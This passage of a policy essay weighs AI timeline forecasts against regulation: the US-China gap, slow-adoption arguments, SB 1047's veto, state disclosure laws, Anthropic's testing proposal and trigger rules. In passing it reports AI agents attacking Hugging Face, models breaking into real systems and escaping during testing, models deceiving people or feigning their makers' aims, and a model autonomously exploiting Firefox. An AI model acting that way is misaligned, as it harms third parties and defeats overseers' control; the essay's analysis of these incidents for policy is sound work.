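Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, put it at 2.7% in April. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. The meaning of these percentages depends on the scale. On Epoch AI's index, 3% is currently about five points, and in early 2026 an eight-point gap corresponded to four months.

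The most recent assessment is also the least favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. An American lead of six to nine months therefore seems likely, though the figures compare only released models, and American companies may have stronger ones they have not released.

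The race argument is right that such a lead is worth more when progress is fast. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a seven-month lead means AI that can complete tasks twice as long. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the same lead means tasks nearly four times as long.

### How much of it testing would cost

How much a rule slows AI development depends on what companies may do while they wait. The Kimi assessment shows that government testers can produce a preliminary result in about a week, at least for one kind of danger. Suppose a more cautious law required a month of testing before each public release. Companies could still train the next model during that month, using the finished one internally to help. Customers would get every model a month late, but the delays would not add up, and the lead in research would hardly change.

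A rule that also barred internal use would cause a much longer delay. If a company builds a new model every three months and needs each one to develop the next, a one-month wait stretches the cycle to four months. In two years, the company would make only as much progress as it used to make in eighteen months. That six-month loss would use up most or all of the American lead if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. They might slow down too, since those that learn from American models would have less to copy.

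The rule that would cause more delay is also the one that addresses the danger Aschenbrenner's forecast makes most urgent, which is AI that speeds up its own development before any public release. A legislator therefore can't answer the race argument just by pointing out that release testing takes little time. The open-ended pause in the Sanders-Casar bill could cause even more delay, since it might easily outlast a nine-month lead. But the race argument gives little reason to oppose release testing, incident reports or stronger protection against theft, which would help preserve the lead.

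### Whether the first to arrive stays ahead

So far the American lead has not grown on its own. American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, yet Chinese companies are still months, not years, behind. Followers can copy published research, distil models or steal them, and they don't need to repeat the leader's failed experiments. For comparison, the United States kept its atomic monopoly for only four years. China also has many companies capable of catching up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese companies that take turns near the front.

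Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that this record is from the wrong period. They expect the lead to grow only once AI does most AI research, because a slightly better model would then build its successor faster, and whoever had more chips could run more AI researchers. The distribution of chips supports their argument, but it is less clear that the process has begun. In September 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the companies' published measurements were not strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. Denain did think OpenAI's researchers were getting a lot of value from coding agents, because their spending on them was doubling every month. METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives Aschenbrenner's supporters some evidence, since it shows that AI speeds up research, but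 it does not show that the gap between companies will widen.

Even a growing lead would not stop rivals from reaching dangerous abilities later. Bogaart and colleagues described a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. To make its advantage decisive, the leader would have to use it to stop others from catching up, perhaps by disabling their data centres. Rivals can foresee this, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to such dominance should expect others to sabotage its AI projects before it gets there.

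Arriving first helps only if the leader can also control what it builds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could do this with current methods, arriving first has no benefit. Much of the disagreement between those who want a ban and those who want speed is about control, even when they expect transformative AI by the same date.

### Whether urgency could favour an agreement

If both governments thought superintelligence was close and might escape control, each would have a reason to slow down as long as the other did too. The strength of that reason depends on who expects to win. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race that does not end in catastrophe. Count victory as 1, defeat and catastrophe as 0, and an equal agreement as 0.5. The leader should then prefer the agreement only if it thinks the race has more than a 37.5% chance of ending in catastrophe, while the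 follower, with a 20% chance of winning, should prefer the agreement whatever the risk. If catastrophe instead counts as −1, as bad as victory is good, the leader's threshold falls to about 17%. The larger its lead, then, the more the leading country must fear losing control before it would accept a deal.

Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty between closely matched rivals would last, because either could win by breaking it at the end. He preferred to secure a clear lead first and offer terms later. Short timelines make cheating more tempting, because a few months of secret work could be enough to win, and they leave inspectors less time to prepare. But the uneven distribution of chips would make inspection easier. By Epoch AI's figures, an agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries that have received about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power since 2022.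 Officials who track chips for export controls also already do part of the inspectors' work.

Neither government seemed to want one in September 2026. Before meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China wanted the same.

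## Two conclusions from doubting near-term forecasts: waiting for evidence and regulating present harms

People who doubt that superintelligence is only a few years away have much less reason to support either a pause or a race to build it first, but they disagree about what governments should do instead. Some would wait for better evidence that AI models are dangerous before restricting them, and meanwhile spend money on protecting society from attacks and accidents of every kind. Others want binding rules now for harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and tend to regard talk of AGI as advertising.

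### The argument from slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and getting people to adopt them. A laboratory can invent quickly, but a hospital still has to test a product, change how its staff work and satisfy regulators. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. AI has met similar obstacles. A sepsis-detection tool from the company Epic did well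 in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having spotted the infection. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Since these delays come after invention, Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. The steep rise in METR's task time horizons therefore doesn't directly refute it, but rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence because people can use AI themselves, so they think AI alone should be compared with people working with AI. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against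 their own interests.

They argue that defences against a superintelligence would make more ordinary dangers worse. If governments licensed AI developers or banned open-weight models, a few companies would control the technology, and a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They propose measures including better cybersecurity, early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They call most of these "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI develops. The exceptions are measures such as promoting open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course, but set no threshold for doing so.

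Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing laws on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor see catastrophic misalignment, in which AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as a similar case because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. This is a good argument for more research but a weaker one for waiting to regulate, because companies keep building stronger AI while the research goes on, whereas watching an asteroid doesn't bring it any closer.

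The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but thought that AI's cyber and biological risks justified restrictions on what companies may sell. They replied in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that slow adoption explains the effect on jobs but does not protect anyone from misuse, because attackers have no staff to retrain or regulator to satisfy. They argue that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do. Automated tools for finding software bugs have outperformed unaided people for years, and although anyone can download them, they have become a standard part of defence. They also think restrictions would gain little time because openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

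They think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it guards against harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release needs little justification by these criteria, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare.

The weakest part of the case for resilience is the government's record. Resilience requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to act, while a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, measures that both they and their opponents want.

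### California's veto

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to evidence when he vetoed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, such as by helping to build weapons or attack infrastructure, and to put safeguards in place. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

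Critics and supporters often treat the veto as a decision to wait for proof, but the message is more mixed than that. Newsom agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. He wanted safety protocols with clear consequences for those who broke them, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Much of his complaint concerned the bill's scope. It selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, so it would have applied strict standards to a large model doing trivial work and ignored a small, specialised model that might be just as dangerous. Those objections have nothing to do with how soon AGI might arrive, and the point about small models would support a broader law. (Anthropic had doubts of its own about the bill.)

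Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, made a similar point in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

A "trajectory analysis" describes where AI capabilities are heading, so Newsom was asking for a better forecast, not refusing to legislate based on forecasts. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he had enlisted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers to help produce it. Their work led to the California report on frontier AI and, a year after the veto, to the transparency law, which requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. No AI catastrophe happened in that year, so the delay seems to have done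 little harm. The same delay would be riskier now that METR's task time horizons are growing much faster.

Newsom was much quicker to act on harms he considered proven. In the 30 days before the veto, he signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI.

### Whether a demand for evidence delays the evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, Li among them, argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that require heavy commitments. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that such a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing.

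The evidence is incomplete partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it. Researchers also produce less evidence about dangers that are hard to measure in a laboratory. A good safety record can mislead them about failures that have not happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986.

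Casper and colleagues also compared calls for evidence on AI with the methods of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They printed three quotations without names and invited readers to guess the speakers, who were a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic writing in 1990, and members of Congress opposing SB 1047. They added that the 2024 article had not disclosed the company ties of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta.

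The similarity between the quotations doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so tobacco's defenders were disputing existing evidence. In 2024 there was far less evidence that AI could cause mass casualties. The comparison works better for access to information. Tobacco companies withheld damaging research, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unequal access to information about AI systems among the causes of the evidence dilemma.

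Casper and colleagues concluded that the first goal of AI law should be to produce evidence. They listed 15 ways to do so and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do considerably more.

Bommasani's group had grown to 20 authors, including Narayanan, by July 2025, when it published proposals much more specific than those of 2024. This time the authors listed company ties, and they acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. They recommended that governments:

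- encourage companies to test models before release and to use outside testers, who would say publicly who paid them and how much access they had;
- require major AI companies to tell the public, as well as governments, about their safety practices;
- collect reports of harm after release, as the United States does for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- protect independent researchers, since the usual terms of service let a company ban or sue someone who gets past a model's safeguards in order to study them;
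- strengthen defences that are already weak without AI, for instance at the suppliers of biological materials that a weapon-maker would need.

They also wanted scientists to work towards a consensus on disputed risks, much as climate scientists do through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The two groups now agree on a good deal. Both want governments to gather evidence actively, and Bommasani's group wants at least one binding rule, the duty to disclose, before the evidence on catastrophic risks is complete. They still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it goes further. The answer depends partly on the forecast horizon, because a database of accidents becomes informative only after companies have reported a fair number of them, and someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 may doubt there is time for that.

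### AGI as a sales pitch

Scholars who want rules for present harms often say that the forecasts hinder such rules. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. It cited Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had dismissed concern about data centres' emissions by saying that people would not solve climate change by cooperating but AI might. The institute also argued that a supposedly unstoppable race to AGI gave governments an excuse to ignore the harm existing systems were doing to their citizens.

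In this view, people who warn of extinction also help the companies, because they make the product seem all-powerful. The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* criticised Bernie Sanders on these grounds in 2026, after he told the Senate that superintelligence could threaten the human race.

These critics have different problems in mind. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, quoted by TechCentral.ie, listed discrimination, violations of privacy, and psychological and environmental harm. The critics would also put the burden of proof on the companies. AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* demands evidence of "tangible, material benefits" before society rebuilds its energy supply and public institutions around AI. Legislators seldom ask for such evidence. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees, found that the committees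 mostly treated AI as unavoidable, gave industry disproportionate influence, and hardly considered slowing or refusing AI's adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor share many of these concerns. They wrote that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, discrimination and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks. A legal scholar reviewing their essay for Jotwell observed that their argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor are warier of broad rules, however. The EU AI Act treats many uses of AI in fields such as hiring and insurance as high-risk. They think this kind of category can be a mistake, because software that scans documents for an insurer is much less dangerous than software that decides claims.

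The claim that AGI is marketing is harder to assess. A company that profits from a forecast has a reason to exaggerate, so a government should look for other evidence, but the motive doesn't make the forecast false. AI Now had some independent evidence. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But a researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI soon by another route.

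### Von der Leyen's "next year"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave these critics a clear example in 2025. In a speech at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. By May she was making the prediction on the Commission's behalf. She told the Annual EU Budget Conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

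She was arguing for a more flexible budget, not for AI rules. She explained that the EU had committed 90% of its money from the start, which left little for surprises such as new technology, floods or heatwaves.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom of information request asking the Commission for the basis of the claim. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that, after a lengthy process, the Commission cited statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei and Altman run companies that build frontier models, and Huang's company sells them chips.

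On 10 November the council published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. It had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They described the executives' claims as "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science", and asked her to check companies' claims about their products and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later the number of signatories had passed 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). In a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman, the council said the Commission had used ChatGPT to generate at least one link in a reply to a request for documents (RTÉ, *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*). The Commission answered that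 its staff use AI responsibly and under human oversight.

RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios". This is hard to reconcile with "we expect" in von der Leyen's speech, but it fits the rest of the speech, because a flexible budget makes sense if nobody knows what AI will be able to do in seven years. Von der Leyen could have based her case on that uncertainty without adopting anyone's date.

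Shrishak and Birhane think such speculation already affects policy. They point to the Commission's expectation, in its AI Continent plan, that the next frontier models will bring a leap towards AGI, and to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. It is unclear how much of the planned expansion stems from a belief in AGI, since a government might want more data centres because it finds today's AI useful.

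"Next year" is now almost over, and von der Leyen never said what would count as approaching human reasoning. Public models can complete some software tasks that take an expert more than a day, which would satisfy many people. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were still giving 2050 as their median year for AGI in the spring of 2026, under a much more demanding definition. Both of her dates are therefore defensible, for different milestones. The scientists' objection to her sources would stand even if the forecast had come true to the letter, because three interested executives were poor grounds for it. (How accurate such forecasts have been in general is a separate question.)

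### What late-2026 capabilities change

After the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 brought them new readers, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* against changing one's view of AI's future because of a single product. The same caution should apply to a single impressive or alarming model. By the end of 2026, however, there was much more evidence to consider than one release.

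The economy in 2026 was still reasonably consistent with slow adoption. According to Thompson, US growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. Naam's comparison of AI's test results with its use inside OpenAI and Google also suggests that strong results take time to reach ordinary work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, has held up less well. They expected that a system would have to work reliably on low-stakes tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early. In 2026 some of the damage happened during testing, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call these engineering failures, and nothing catastrophic followed. But a rule that applied only to products on sale would have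 covered neither case. AI companies can also use their own models in research without the delays that slow a hospital's adoption of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting access has become weaker for cyberattacks. In June 2026 US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI* reported that, according to Anthropic and its partners, the company's Mythos model could search large amounts of code for unknown weaknesses and combine them without human help. The Chinese model that broke into Firefox showed that openly available models have such abilities too. Defenders can use the same tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But many defenders are hospitals, schools and small agencies, the kind of organisation they expect to adopt AI slowly, while attackers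 can start using a model the day it comes out.

Slow adoption thus makes delaying a release more valuable than they allow. Keeping a new model from the public might gain defenders about half a year, judging by how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber ability. A software company could fix many of its bugs in that time, but a hospital could not replace its network. Governments would need to invest in resilience either way, and their recommendation to do so has held up well. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which calls their view of AI "deeply wrong", allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders can't risk slowing down while attackers speed up.

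Those who asked for evidence now have more of it, at least about hacking. In July 2025 Bommasani's group, following the first International AI Safety Report, still listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks with only partial evidence. Someone who opposed binding rules in 2024 only because proof was lacking should now be willing to consider rules on models that can break into computers. The evidence on the other two risks is thinner, though the escapes during testing are relevant to loss of control. Opponents can still say they need more evidence, because Newsom's veto message never specified how much would be enough.

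The critics of AGI marketing have to give up some of their scepticism about capabilities. METR and government testers don't sell the models they measure, so their results can't be dismissed as advertising, even if executives' predicted dates for AGI can. But almost nothing these critics want from the law depends on that scepticism. A biased hiring tool does the same harm whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never, so most of their rules count as no-regret measures. They now have less reason to treat rules for frontier models as a distraction. A law on hiring or privacy mainly binds the organisations that use AI, and would not cover a developer whose agents escape during a test. Someone who cares only about past harm could also support a rule on such escapes, since the attack on Hugging Face has already happened.

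## The case for staged rules that tighten as evidence arrives

A government unsure which forecast to believe can still ask how much it would regret each measure if powerful AI came later than expected. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered this question in *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter. He thought powerful AI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current term, perhaps as early as the end of 2026, but he was uneasy about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right.

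### Measures that depend on the forecast

Until then Clark had recommended only no-regret measures, which would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. He wanted independent organisations that could test models, closer government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at frontier AI companies. He thought these measures would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived by 2027.

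He then described three horizon-dependent measures, which are worth their drawbacks only if powerful AI comes soon. The first was security strict enough to stop hackers and disloyal employees. It would make work at an AI company very unpleasant and slow research, and companies might later abandon it as too burdensome. The second was mandatory outside testing before release, which would also slow development and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047. The third was to warn loudly about specific misuses of AI, perhaps with demonstrations. If the misuse never happened, officials might ignore later warnings, and even if the forecast was right, a demonstration could give attackers ideas.

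Much of the regret Clark feared is political, because a failed measure makes the next one harder to pass. But he sorted measures into two lists without estimating the downsides of any of them, and the sorting depends on those downsides. Security is on both lists and differs only in degree. Clark left the choice open, and a legislator could reasonably treat testing that applied only to public releases as a no-regret measure, because it would hardly affect the American lead in research.

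### Amodei's argument for going beyond transparency

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory testing, one of the measures Clark had hesitated over. Amodei, its chief executive, explained the change in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then would probably have created pointless work and missed the main dangers.

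Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. He warned that if a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter may take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Legislatures can't amend a statute as easily as a company can rewrite its policy. He therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that legislators could use the evidence to write better-targeted laws later.

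He changed his mind mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the danger to cybersecurity plain. He thinks biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously may not be far behind. His case for testing therefore rests on evidence of the cybersecurity danger and on forecasts of the other two.

Amodei would regulate frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. His proposal has five elements:

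- a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three;
- the government could block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism;
- the testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects;
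- companies would have to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and regularly test their own defences;
- companies would have to report serious incidents promptly.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would report on their risks at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. The Sanders-Casar pause uses the same computing threshold, but to stop development instead of testing the resulting models.

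The framework is less definite about the power to block. It offers several options and suggests that governments could start with a lighter one. For example, an agency might have to go to court. Or it might be allowed to act only on specified grounds, such as an inadequate evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger.

Amodei does not yet ask for stricter rules because he thinks doing so would repeat the mistake he wanted to avoid in 2024. He wrote that the most powerful AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and would then need stricter rules, but that nobody can target those rules well today.

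Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposal. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the proposal, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026). It already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, so a mandate would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that does little. The staged approach also lets it keep building and selling stronger models, which a pause would not. Amodei's main evidence of danger is also evidence that his company's product is powerful.

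But some parts of the proposal would hurt Anthropic. The government could block its models, and Anthropic could still be sued under state law even if it complied with the federal rules. The spending and revenue thresholds exempt small companies, which weakens the usual suspicion that a large company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic's interest is a better reason to question the proposal's omissions, especially the lack of any limit on training, than to reject its provisions.

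### What the state disclosure laws require

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. All three laws follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they will do if it is. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using models internally. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic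 risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
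| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside assessment | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from a stolen model or one that has escaped control, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face only if the agents had used deception to bypass OpenAI's own controls.

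Legislators removed stronger requirements from two of the bills. The first version of New York's bill would have prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*). The final version has no such prohibition (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before passing the bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

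Illinois then made outside audits compulsory, so the laws have tightened a little. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A New York bill from May 2026 would address this by making the state set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year (New York State Senate, 2026). Companies disagree about going further. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill and recommended an audit like the one in Illinois.

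### How a trigger rule works

Legislatures could also pass trigger rules, which take effect only when a stated capability or risk appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, called such rules if-then commitments. His essay, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), works through an example about chemical and biological weapons:

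1. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability. In this case, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. It states the safeguards that a model with this capability needs. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.
3. It tests models to see how close they are to the tripwire.
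4. If a model gets there before the safeguards are ready, the company delays its release and, if necessary, further development.

Karnofsky thought this could appeal to people with very different timelines. Those who expect the capability soon would expect the rule to bring in important safeguards soon, while those who think the capability is decades away, or will never come, would expect the rule to require little beyond the tests.

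Testing is the hard part of staged rules. Nobody could allow the most direct experiment, which would ask people without expertise to build and release a weapon with the model's help. Researchers can instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI, see where the expert's advice helps most, and turn those conversations into automatic tests.

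In 2024 most testers simply asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be unable to guide a real project. A model may also seem weaker than it is because the testers prompted it badly, or stronger because it has memorised similar questions.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies along these lines by 2024. Karnofsky (2026) explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies prepare, because a company that had named the safeguards it needed would be embarrassed not to have them in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such company policies served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act.

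Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause in a new version of its policy issued on 24 February 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic reasoned that holding back while competitors went ahead would not make the world safer.

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had argued for the change. He wrote that political will to slow AI when safety required it had fallen well short of his hopes. His 2024 essay had also suggested "escape clauses" that would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic had presented its own promise as unconditional. One said that employees had described the promise as binding more than a dozen times, and argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if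 it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Both sides' accounts support putting triggers into law, so that they bind domestic competitors too and a company can't drop them at will. The state laws do only part of this. They allow fines against a company that breaks its own framework, but the company sets the thresholds and can weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

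Governments also need to define in advance what would trigger stricter rules. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical 2020 rule that would have paused AI development if models appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their makers' aims. Models have since done such things, and nobody has paused. No such rule existed, so few people would have called this a violation. In his essay, Amodei expects that stricter measures may become necessary but does not say which test result would show that they are.

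### Whether a trigger would go off in time

A trigger has to go off early enough for the company to finish its safeguards, and how early that is depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the safeguards take a year to build. If the dangerous ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's task time horizon recently has, it grows about tenfold in that year, so the trigger must go off when models have a tenth of the ability that would be dangerous. With the older doubling time of seven months, the trigger could wait until they have about 30% of it. (METR doesn't measure danger directly, and a dangerous ability might appear more suddenly than this.)

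A trigger rule therefore does not require forecasting a date, but setting its threshold still requires forecasting how fast AI will progress. People who expect rapid progress will want a low threshold, which would impose safeguards on many models that are not yet dangerous. People who expect slow progress will think most of those safeguards unnecessary. This disagreement makes Karnofsky's compromise harder to accept once someone has to choose the threshold.

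Someone must also be able to act on the result. The state laws do not give officials the power to stop a release, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Amodei's proposal would create that power, but Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of a rival proposal from OpenAI, whose evaluator could not block a model at all. It said that most of what the system needed had yet to be built. Clark put training and funding evaluators on his no-regret list in March 2025. A government that puts this off won't be able to enforce a trigger when it needs one.

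The federal government was able to block access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 without a trigger rule. But without such a rule, companies cannot know in advance what will prompt an order or what they must do to have it lifted.

Even with a good test and a strong regulator, staged rules work only if there is time to act between the warning and the harm. One reader of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a 2024 proposal for a treaty with triggers of this kind, asked whether it meant racing "to the brink" and hoping to stop there. Whether it does depends on the danger. Someone who gets advice on a biological weapon still has to build the weapon, and a company that learns in testing that its model can give such advice can choose not to release it. But a company can't take back weights it has already published, so open-weight models have to be tested before release.

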